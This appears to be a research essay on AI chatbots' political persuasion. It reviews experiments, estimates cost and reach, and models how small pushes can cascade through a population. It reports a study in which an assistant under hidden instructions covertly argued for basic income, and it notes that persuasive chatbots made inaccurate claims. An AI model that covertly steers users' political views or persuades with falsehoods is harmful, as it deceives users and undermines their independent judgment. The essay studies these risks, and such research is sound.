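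False claims didn't hurt the chatbots much either. In the contest with experts, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. So an audience can't be relied on to punish a dishonest persuader, and the accuracy of AI persuasion depends largely on whoever builds and instructs the model. Instructions may not be enough, though. In an article quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

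### How long the change lasts

One conversation can still have some effect months later, but most of the effect disappears. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. PsyPost reports that about a third remained after several weeks in Lin's study.

In the longest follow-up, from the contest with experts, 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

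If people kept losing 60% of the remaining shift each month, almost nothing would be left after five months. The fading therefore seems to slow after an early drop, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies. A lasting shift of about two points from a 14-minute conversation would still be useful to a campaign that could arrange millions of them. The lasting shift also suggests that participants weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for most of a year.

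### From opinions to actions

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, success at changing opinions didn't predict success at winning signatures, and people's own reports of how much they had learned help explain why. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, reported learning correlated strongly with changes in support for the petition (0.87) but not with signing it (−0.15).

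The choice of strategy also mattered less for actions than for support. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, while their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The strategy that raised signing most let the AI mix all the others during the conversation. Someone who wants people to act may therefore gain more from getting them into a conversation than from finding the best argument.

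The signatures were real, since participants had to leave the survey, enter their name and email address on another website and agree to receive updates. The first experiment also let people click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the cause. Those who heard the argument clicked 2.3 more times on average, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

AI also did better than professionals at raising money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. People who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, and people who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about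 four and a half months later. Like signing a petition, giving away part of a £1 bonus takes little commitment.

### What a paid conversation measures

All these results come from people who were paid to hold the conversation, so they measure only acceptance, the second of Zaller's two steps. If only one person in 20 would hold such a conversation in ordinary life, an effect of 13 points on those people would move the population average by 0.65 points.

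Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fee, yet they averaged seven. But they had chosen to take part in research, and no rival chatbot or friend argued back. The researchers also chose many issues on which opinion had room to move. The setting could matter a lot. A human advertisement that Chen and colleagues tested moved support by 13.5 percentage points in their survey, whereas campaigns on ballot measures have moved votes by an average of only 3.2 points in field experiments. The issues and campaigns differ, so the gap only loosely indicates how much a survey exaggerates.

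People may also become more resistant as they learn what chatbots can do. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short warnings before the conversation cut its persuasive effect by 48% without significantly lowering people's general trust in AI. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not had the same result in earlier research, so what people learn about AI may matter more than knowing they are dealing with AI.

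The experiments could also understate AI's influence for other reasons. Participants in the Lin study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and people who don't expect an argument may be less guarded. Most participants spoke with an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, but hundreds of millions of people use the same assistant every week and may come to trust it, the situation that worried Barnes. Repeated conversations might also keep an effect from fading, although none of these studies tested that.

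A survey experiment also measures effects only on its participants. If a participant repeated the chatbot's argument to five friends and persuaded one, the measured effect would be the same as if the participant had told nobody.

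## How much of that effect survives in ordinary life?

Very little of the effect survives when a chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about universal basic income gained 21 percentage points in a hypothetical ballot, while eight weeks of covert argument gained 1. A campaign could invite people to open conversations instead, but it would have to find people willing to have them.

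### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 of them enrolled. To make the new chatbot feel familiar, they asked people who already used AI to have their usual model write a summary of their preferences and to bring it with them. After four weeks of small paid tasks, such as planning a trip, they randomly assigned 1,422 people to the covert persuader, 1,106 to an ordinary chatbot, and 632 to an ordinary chatbot followed by one open persuasive conversation.

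The covert chatbot had hidden instructions to work one or two sentences about basic income into conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could raise the subject only once per conversation.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and it did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Some of those mentions were too balanced to count as persuasion, so 60% of the group saw at least one mention, but only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its case.

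The resulting shift was 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. It passed the preregistered test, which checked only whether the effect was above zero, so covert persuasion probably worked a little. Even among people who encountered an argument, the estimated effect was only a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36, so a lack of openings to argue can't fully explain the gap.

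The same two models were persuasive in a separate survey experiment, where a single open conversation moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The covert versions had far less room to argue, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open version.

An earlier trial on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can work when someone steers people to the subject. The researchers told the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks after the first measurement and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, after about nine weeks.

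Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose response, a larger effect on people who received more of the treatment. They replayed each participant's earlier conversations under the covert instructions to predict who would offer the most openings for persuasion. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third were no more persuaded.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot can wear people down by repetition, because the two groups differed by about one conversation in eight weeks and nobody in the experiment was heavily exposed to persuasion. If every persuasive conversation had added the same small amount, the gap between the groups would have been about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

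Timing seems to have mattered more. The effect was 0.10 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the previous week. Participants' own behaviour determined who fell into these groups, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. But it suggests that the effect of a passing remark fades within days. If so, a company that wanted to influence an election would gain most in the last days before the vote.

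### What users noticed

Even this restrained persuader made people more suspicious. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, the covert group rated theirs as more biased and as trying harder to persuade them, each by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about the same amount. So far, though, they trusted the chatbot as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages.

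Users would probably notice much more if a chatbot argued harder. The open conversation raised the rating for "trying to persuade" by 1.55 standard deviations, about 12 times as much as the covert chatbot did. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that covert-group participants had sent. An AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher on average. A company with competitors therefore faces a trade-off between changing its users' minds and keeping them. Outside auditors could also catch the company by sending the same questions repeatedly and comparing the answers over time.

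Some features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants to chat and added economic news to the platform. Politicians from both American parties have also endorsed ideas similar to basic income, so effects on a polarised issue would probably be smaller.

The experiment may also understate what a determined company could achieve. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and participants had used it for just four weeks before the persuasion began. Participants also knew that the study might expose them to persuasive material. A company could steer people in other ways, such as by choosing which sources the chatbot cites. Because the experiment compared members of one society, it could not have detected a change that spread to everyone. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because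 the effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of either shift lasted.

### What a vote costs

Open persuasion works much better, but people have to agree to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how much this requirement reduces the effect. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. The researchers then tried three ways of recruiting people for conversations.

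| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms, plus $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

A lasting effect of 5 points means one extra supporter for every 20 conversations, so the cost per vote is 20 times the cost of a conversation. The AI cost only about five cents a conversation, and nearly all the money went to finding people.

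Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with unskippable YouTube ads would cost about $100. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive in a real campaign, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which cut the lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05, and assumed that 1,000 viewings would cost $50.

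But they assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect, which heavily favours it in the comparison. If the advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect, the experts' median estimate, they would cost about $7 per vote. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost about $340 to $530 per vote. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people from the survey panel engaged with it more readily than people who came from the Meta advertisements.

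Newer models are more persuasive. In their later experiments, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 20.3 points on the same question. If the same proportion of that effect lasted, the original costs would fall by about a third, to between $31 and $47.

Reach was a much tighter limit than price. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering a dollar, and it produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million people, about half of all American adults, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Even that may be too high, because people tend to respond more readily to a university than to other senders.

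Suppose a campaign wanted conversations with 5% of American adults, about 13 million people. At $2.64 each, the conversations would cost only about $34 million. But at the response rate on Meta, the campaign would have to show its advertisement to nearly 1.5 billion people, more than five times the number of American adults.

### How often people talk politics with a chatbot

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't need to recruit anyone, but its users seldom bring up politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used data released by Anthropic, Claude's maker, and found that politics made up about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and nearly half ended in an explanation.

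The share was still low as the midterm elections approached. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. On their own platform, 0.7% of conversations during the experiment were about the midterms. Claude's users may differ from those of other assistants, but the 0.51% and 0.7% figures are close.

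Even a small share of conversations can involve many people. At 0.5%, someone who has ten conversations a week would average one about elections every 20 weeks. Free Systems also estimated that May primaries in eight states increased the political share of conversations by about 20%.

Surveys suggest that most people don't yet want this kind of help. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 American adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63% were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May survey in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68% expected to use news articles.

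Those who do ask may be unusually open to influence. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT, and other voters who use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A chatbot's information is most likely to be new to voters in such races, and Broockman and Kalla found that new information persuades best. Chatbots have also recommended candidates and given wrong facts about voting, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

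Campaigns that send out their own chatbots face dislike as well as indifference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Each person then read a description of an opposing campaign that wanted to discuss it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI would hold the conversation and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

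People rated outreach by AI as less acceptable than outreach by a human, by 0.5 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and said they would be more likely to avoid future campaign contact. But using AI made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the AI version, perhaps because a machine is less awkward to argue with.

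Dislike may therefore damage the sender's reputation more than it reduces the number of conversations. But participants' willingness to talk was hypothetical. In the United States, they rated their interest at about 3.6 out of 7, whereas fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid advertisement on Meta had a conversation with more than one message.

### Adding the steps together

These results can be combined into a simple estimate that assumes nobody influences anybody else:

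The total shift equals reach, times the share of those reached who have a persuasive conversation, times the effect of that conversation, times the share of the effect that persists, minus the effect of opposing persuasion.

The table covers two cases. In the first, a company quietly instructs its assistant to favour one side. In the second, a campaign persuades 5% of adults to have one open conversation about a month before a vote. Both use the basic-income results, so they apply to an issue on which few people have firm views.

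| Step | Covert steering by one assistant | Open conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50% of the electorate (assumed) | All adults (assumed) |
| Share who have a persuasive conversation | 51% (measured) | 5% (assumed) |
| Effect on them | 2 points (implied by the 1-point average) | 21 points (measured) |
| Share that persists until the vote | 100%, because steering continues (assumed) | 38% (from other experiments) |
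| Opposing persuasion | None (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| Total | About 0.5 points | About 0.4 points |

The covert case depends on a generous assumption about reach. NPR, citing a Pew survey, reports that about half of American adults use a chatbot, so one company would need nearly all of them as users. The measured 1-point effect also came from people who were paid to chat. Its 95% interval, halved to match the assumed reach, runs from −0.8 to about 1.9 points, so the true total could be zero.

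The 5% is the least certain number in the open case. Replacing it with the 0.9% that the advertisement on Meta achieved would reduce the total to 0.07 points. The 38% is firmer, because that share of the effect remained after five weeks in the 2025 costing study, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar share after a month.

The covert estimate should also be lower because the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's existing view. If a company pushed one side in an evenly divided electorate, about half its users would already agree, and its gain would be nearer 0.25 points. This matters less for the open conversations, because Chen and colleagues got their 20-point effect on immigration by arguing the same side with everyone.

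Half a point could decide a very close vote. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.5-point gain in vote share would move the margin by a full point. In 2020 Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.6. In 2016 Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. A 1-point change would have reversed any of these results, and the halved covert estimate would have reversed the three closest.

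But those contests were between candidates voters already knew well. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, conversations moved ratings of the presidential candidates by about four points out of 100. If votes also moved by four points, which is an assumption, open conversations with 5% of adults would produce a lasting gain of 0.08 points. The margin would move by less than 0.2 points, too little to change the result even in Georgia. The larger totals apply better to ballot measures and minor offices, where fewer people have already made up their minds.

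### What would raise the total

The additive estimate can grow a good deal without any spread between people if more of them discuss politics with assistants. If 20% of adults had an open conversation instead of 5%, the second case would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 points. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the people who already raise politics with chatbots tend to be the most engaged and are usually the hardest to persuade. Later users might be easier to persuade but less interested.

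A dominant provider would have greater reach and face less opposition. Suppose that half the electorate uses an assistant that steers one way and a quarter uses a rival that steers the other way with equal skill. The 0.5-point gain would fall to 0.25 points. If the rival closed, the gain would return to 0.5 points, and the first company could increase it by picking up the rival's users. People who noticed the bias would also have no other assistant to switch to, so the company would lose fewer users by trying to persuade them.

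Subtracting one side's effect from the other's is a simplification, though. Velez et al. and Chen et al. tested one persuader at a time, so their results can't show what happens when opposing chatbots argue with the same person. Their effects might cancel out, or hearing both might make people harder for either to persuade.

Training persuasion into a model could increase the effect of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose a small model's replies, which raised the small model's effect by about half. The same improvement would raise the covert effect from 0.5 points to 0.75. An assistant whose covert arguments worked as well as an open conversation would gain more than 5 points with the same reach, but it would probably have to argue at greater length, and users would notice. If the bias came from training, auditors would find no hidden instruction and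 would have to look for the bias in the assistant's answers.

Finally, there might be no opposing side. Suppose a government made one assistant the only one available, 80% of adults used it, and half of those users had an open persuasive conversation. With the same 21-point effect and the same fading, opinion would shift by 3.2 points. If the conversations were frequent enough to prevent fading, it would shift by 8.4 points. All the reach figures here are assumptions, and no experiment has tested persuasion under a monopoly. A shift of that size would decide many elections, but a policy that 70% of people opposed would still be unpopular.

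### What a ruler would do with cheap persuasion

The estimates so far treat persuasion as a push in one fixed direction, but someone who could persuade cheaply for years might have a different aim. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite, meaning any group that chooses policy but needs majority support to carry it out. In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and its preference can change between periods. It can change the share of the public that supports each policy, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

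If less than half the public supports its policy, and the model lets it choose how far to move opinion, the elite pays to raise support to exactly 50%, provided the policy is worth the cost. Suppose the policy is worth 1 unit to the elite, and moving opinion costs 25 times the square of the share of the public moved. The elite would pay to move at most 20% of the public, since 25 × 0.2² = 1. If AI cut that cost to a quarter, the limit would double to 40%.

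An elite that thinks ahead also wants to be able to reverse course. If 90% of people support today's policy, switching to the other one later would be expensive. Kunievsky proves that whenever a single elite changes opinion, it moves opinion towards an even split. It may even spend money to weaken support for a policy it currently favours. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split.

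Competition can reverse this. Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and alternates in power with the first. An evenly divided public is then a risk to the elite in power, because the rival can cheaply win it over. The elite in power may prefer to build a majority just large enough that overturning it would cost the rival more than the rival would gain. In the example above, 70% support would be safe if the rival could afford to move only 20% of the public. If persuasion became four times cheaper, the elite would need 90% support to be safe.

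If persuasion costs fell further, either side could overturn the other's majority. In Kunievsky's simulations, two elites with very cheap persuasion therefore both push opinion back towards an even split. Competition prevents permanent division only while persuasion remains fairly expensive.

The model describes what elites would want to do if persuasion worked, so it is not evidence that AI can persuade at this scale. It also assumes that opinion stays wherever the last elite left it. In the experiments, most of the shift from a single conversation disappeared within weeks, so a real elite would have to keep paying for persuasion to hold a large majority. Keeping a divided public close to 50% would require smaller changes, and an elite that managed it could decide policy with shifts of half a point, about what the covert case above would produce.

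## How can a small push cause a large change?

The totals in the previous section assume that people don't influence each other. Threshold models show how much such influence can matter. In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If those thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, all 100 people riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, only one person riots.

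Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that a cascade reaches everyone only if, at every stage, more people are willing to act than are already acting. In the original crowd, when one person is rioting, two people have thresholds of 1 or less, so the riot grows. After the swap, only one person has a threshold that low, and that person is already rioting, so the riot stops growing.

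The swap raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. Even a far more willing crowd may not riot. If all 100 people would join after seeing one rioter, the average threshold would be 1, but nobody would start.

### From a crowd to a population

In a large population, let r be the share of people now acting, and let F(r) be the share whose threshold is at most r. If 10% of people are acting and 14% have thresholds of 10% or less, participation rises to 14%. It then moves to the share of people with thresholds of 14% or less, and so on. Participation stops changing when it reaches an equilibrium, a level at which r = F(r).

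An equilibrium is stable when the slope of F at that point is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. The slope is how many percentage points of people become willing to act when participation rises by one point. Suppose participation rises by chance to one point above an equilibrium. If the slope is 0.5, the extra point makes only half a point of people willing, so participation falls back, provided that people drop out when too few others are acting. If the slope is 1.5, the extra point makes 1.5 points of people willing, they bring in more, and participation keeps climbing.

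A population can have more than one equilibrium. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, this was the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models at about the same time as Granovetter. The tipping point is an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones. Participation falls to the lower stable level if it starts below the tipping point and rises to the higher one if it starts above. The same people, with the same thresholds, could therefore nearly all end up at home or nearly all in the street, depending on how many were acting at the start.

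### The social multiplier

The slope also gives the social multiplier. Suppose a campaign directly persuades an extra 1% of people to act. If the slope is s, they bring in another s% of people, who bring in another s%² of people, and so on. The total is 1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s) percent. At a slope of 0.5, the total is 2%, and at a slope of 0.9, it is 10%.

*The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) examines the problem of inferring individual behaviour from group behaviour when one person's actions change a neighbour's incentives or information. If a campaign raised a town's participation by 10 points, it might have directly prompted only one person in 100 to take part, while the other nine responded to their neighbours.

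The formula is an approximation that fails as the slope nears 1. It assumes a constant slope, but the slope can change as participation rises and reaches people with different thresholds. At a slope of exactly 1, the formula gives an infinite answer, although participation can't pass 100%. In the model, participation instead climbs until it reaches the next stable equilibrium, which may be slightly higher or may include almost everybody.

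### A one-point push in two populations

Granovetter also studied crowds whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the average. When the average threshold was 25% and the standard deviation, a measure of how much thresholds vary, was at most about 12.2 points, no more than about 6% of the crowd rioted. When the standard deviation was just above 12.2 points, nearly everyone did.

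Changing the average can have the same effect. The table gives the solutions of r = F(r) for four averages, with the standard deviation fixed at 12 points and nobody acting at the start. The tipping point is the share of people who would have to be acting, or be believed by everyone to be acting, for the rest to follow. The last column shows how large a randomly chosen committed minority, a group that acts whatever others do, would have to be to bring in everybody else.

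| Average threshold | Share who end up acting | Tipping point | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04% | 35.6% | 16.5% |
| 39% | 0.06% | 34.1% | 15.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
| 24% | Nearly 100% | None | None |

Lowering the average threshold by one percentage point means each person will act when the share of others already acting is one point smaller. Lowering the average from 40% to 39% adds about two participants per 10,000 people, but lowering it from 25% to 24% raises participation from 4% to nearly 100%.

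When the average threshold is 25%, about 1.9% of people have thresholds of zero or less and act unprompted. Their example raises participation to 2.7%, then 3.2%, and the increases shrink until participation settles at 4.0%. When the average is 24%, 2.3% of people start, and after five rounds participation is still only 6% and growth per round has fallen by almost half. But participation keeps growing, reaching 9% in the ninth round and then 11%, 14%, 19%, 35% and 82% in the next five. Someone who watched only the first five rounds would probably conclude that the movement was dying out.

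The multiplier formula does not predict this. At the 4% equilibrium the slope is 0.72, so the multiplier is 3.6. Lowering everyone's threshold by one point adds about 0.8 points of participation directly, so the formula gives a final level of about 7%.

A push of less than a full point would be enough, because the 4% equilibrium disappears once the average threshold falls below about 24.7%, a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by about that much. But opinions are different from thresholds, and none of the persuasion experiments measured whether a conversation changes how many others a person needs to see act before acting themselves. Even a one-point push would tip this population only if its average threshold were already between about 24.7% and 25.7%.

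Reversing the change would be much harder than causing it. Suppose people stop acting when participation falls below their threshold. Raising the average threshold back to 25% would then have almost no effect, because nearly everyone would still see nearly everyone else acting. Participation would not collapse until the average threshold rose above about 75%. This persistence of a new state after the push ends is called hysteresis.

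### The role of chance

Even in one city, crowds can behave differently from day to day just because different people turn up. Granovetter imagined a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody would start a riot. In another 14%, one person would start but nobody would join, because nobody had a threshold of 1%. So over half the crowds would produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd whose thresholds exactly matched the city's.

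If each incident has an independent 10% chance of growing into a large riot, a town with ten incidents has a 65% chance of at least one large riot. Similarly, someone who could easily try to start a cascade in many places would be more likely to succeed at least once than someone who could try in only one.

Chance also affects individual decisions. Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes act before reaching their threshold or fail to act after passing it, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew random crowds of 100 with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2 points, at Granovetter's critical value. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds tipped. When people made errors, nearly all the crowds tipped within 25 rounds, because a few people who acted too early filled the gaps between thresholds. Crowds of 1,000 tipped within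 ten rounds, while crowds of ten remained unpredictable.

If real populations behave like this, a large one is unlikely to stay just short of a tipping point for long, because ordinary chance events would push it over. A persuader would therefore find few populations in that state, except where something, such as the risk of arrest, had recently changed.

### When people hide what they think

These calculations take thresholds as given. What a persuader would have to change depends on why people wait for others. One reason is that open dissent is dangerous. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view.

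In Kuran's model, each person chooses whether to publicly support the government or the opposition by weighing the rewards of supporting a side against the discomfort of hiding their real view. The rewards grow with the number of people on that side, and the discomfort grows with the distance between the person's public and private positions. People ignore whether the country would be better off, because one person's public stance can't decide that. Private opinion can therefore turn against a government while almost everyone still supports it in public.

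A revolution can begin when people come to expect a larger opposition, if enough of them are privately ready, or when the rewards and punishments change, for instance because the police become less harsh. Kuran concludes that a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution but can't set one off by itself. In one example, everyone publicly backs the government and will continue to unless people expect more than 20% to back the opposition. Even after private opinion shifts so that a fifth of the population completely prefers the opposition, everyone still backs the government in public, and the expected opposition needed to start a revolution falls only from 20% to 15%.

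Kuran uses the theory to explain why the Iranian revolution of 1979 surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found the country stable. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately doubted in early 1978 that it would succeed. Khomeini used strikes and demonstrations to show that most people opposed the Shah, and told followers that the soldiers were secretly on their side. The Shah had eased repression, which made open opposition less risky. Khomeini also tried to change people's private views by promising different things to religious people, the poor and Marxists.

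A persuader in such a country would mainly have to change what people believe most others think or do (the perceived norm). Private conversations could help, but people who believed they were alone in their views would stay silent. An AI that truthfully told them how many others agreed might have more effect than one that argued against the government.

But this conclusion assumes, as in the example above, that even the government's strongest opponents stay silent if they expect to be alone. If a few people would speak out even then, as in the populations in the table, changing more people's private views could create enough of them to start a cascade.

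Later models let private views respond to public ones as well. In *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues, 2026), people who believe what they say in public change their stated view only if every member of a small group of contacts says the opposite. People who are hiding their view will reveal it once a single member of the group expresses the same view. A lone dissenter therefore has little effect on sincere supporters but can lead hidden opponents to speak up. Whether the population shows hysteresis depends partly on how many contacts people have.

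### When people copy those who may know better

People sometimes follow others because the others may know something they don't. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than wrong, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

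Suppose people decide in turn whether to adopt something, and each has a private clue about its value and can see the earlier choices. The first person follows their own clue. The second follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt, the third should adopt even with a clue against it, because the two earlier choices outweigh a single clue. The third person's choice therefore gives the fourth no new information, so the fourth and everyone after them are in the same position. This is an informational cascade, in which it is sensible for people to ignore their own information.

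Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even if the clues are barely better than a coin toss, the chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%. If each clue is right 70% of the time, then by the formula in Bikhchandani and colleagues, the population settles on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. In that case, 100 people who pooled their clues would almost certainly choose correctly.

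These cascades are also easy to break. Even after 1,000 people have adopted, their choices reflect only the evidence of the first few. Publishing one opposing clue, as reliable as any individual's, is therefore enough to make people use their own clues again. A preference or pressure to conform, by contrast, would tend to stabilise behaviour, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021).

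A persuader could start an informational cascade by changing what people believe the first few others chose, for instance with false reviews or invented early support. It could also give people evidence directly. A private argument as strong as a typical clue would sway only listeners whose own clue also pointed against the popular choice. Making the same argument publicly could end the cascade for everyone who decided later. A rival could end a cascade just as easily, so such cascades are unreliable for anyone who wants a lasting change.

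### When people see only their own contacts

In Granovetter's basic model, everybody can see everybody else. In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts adapted the model to a network, where people respond to the fraction of their own contacts who have acted. At a threshold of 25%, someone with four contacts will act after one of them does, while someone with 20 contacts will wait until five have acted.

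A single person can start a large cascade only if it can spread through people whom one contact is enough to sway. This happens only when people have a moderate number of contacts. If they have very few, the network breaks into separate pieces and the cascade dies out, and if they have many, hardly anyone responds to just one. Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but can reach almost everyone.

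A persuader would need to make people more willing to act in places where their contacts are also nearly willing, or change who is connected to whom. A social media company could change those connections by choosing whose posts people see. Starting with a famous person would matter less than starting with someone whose contacts, and whose contacts' contacts, were easy to sway.

Friendship can also stop a cascade. Granovetter simulated many patterns of friendship in a crowd of 100, giving friends more influence than strangers. In the crowd with one person at each threshold, the most common result was a single rioter, because the chain works only if each person responds to the total number of rioters, and the extra influence of friends changes that count. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, friendships rarely produced more than five to ten rioters. Small changes to the network were therefore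 much better at stopping a riot of the whole crowd than at starting one.

### When one contact is not enough

People can pick up news from a single contact, but they often adopt risky, costly or unfamiliar behaviour only after seeing several others do it. Damon Centola and Michael Macy called this pattern complex contagion in 2007. It contradicts some common advice about how to spread an idea.

A behaviour can spread round a ring of people in which each person knows the two nearest people on either side and acts only after two contacts have. If two neighbours start, the person beside them knows both and joins, the next person then knows two people who have acted, and so on round the ring. If someone on the far side is also friends with one of the starters, a rumour would cross that tie at once, but the behaviour would not, because that person knows only one person who has acted. Long-distance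 ties therefore speed up rumours, whereas complex contagion, in which people act only after several contacts have, needs groups whose members know one another.

Mass persuasion would therefore waste much of its effect if it were spread thinly. Suppose an AI persuades 1% of a country, scattered at random, and each person has ten contacts. Only about 0.4% of people would have two or more persuaded contacts. If the same number of successes fell in a tenth of the country's communities, 10% of the people there would be persuaded and about 26% would have two or more persuaded contacts. That is about six times as many people nationwide as in the scattered case. The persuader would need to change the private views of people who share contacts, or change ties so that the people it had persuaded shared them.

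Movement can help a small group change a larger one. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed minorities whose members sometimes swapped places with a neighbour and so met new people. Even modest movement sharply reduced the minority needed to convert the rest. In many settings the minority eventually converted everyone, and only the time it took varied. Memory slowed the change, because people who remembered the old behaviour were harder to convert. In experiments with real groups, the necessary minority has usually been around 20% to 30%.

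### Can threshold models be wrong?

The main weakness of these models is that researchers rarely observe people's thresholds before they act. A modeller can explain a protest that spread by assuming there were no gaps between thresholds, and one that failed by assuming a gap where it stopped. Some distribution of thresholds will fit almost any outcome, so a good fit afterwards is little evidence that the model is right. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, describes cascade models as one of the strongest currents in the debate over the Arab Spring, but that debate was about uprisings that had already happened.

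The way groups resolve ties can greatly shift the tipping point at which an opinion wins. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2024) models people who repeatedly discuss an issue in groups of four and adopt the majority view. If groups that split two against two always settle on the new opinion, it needs a starting share of about 23% to win. If they always settle on the old one, the new opinion needs about 77%. Few surveys would measure which way people lean when their friends are evenly divided.

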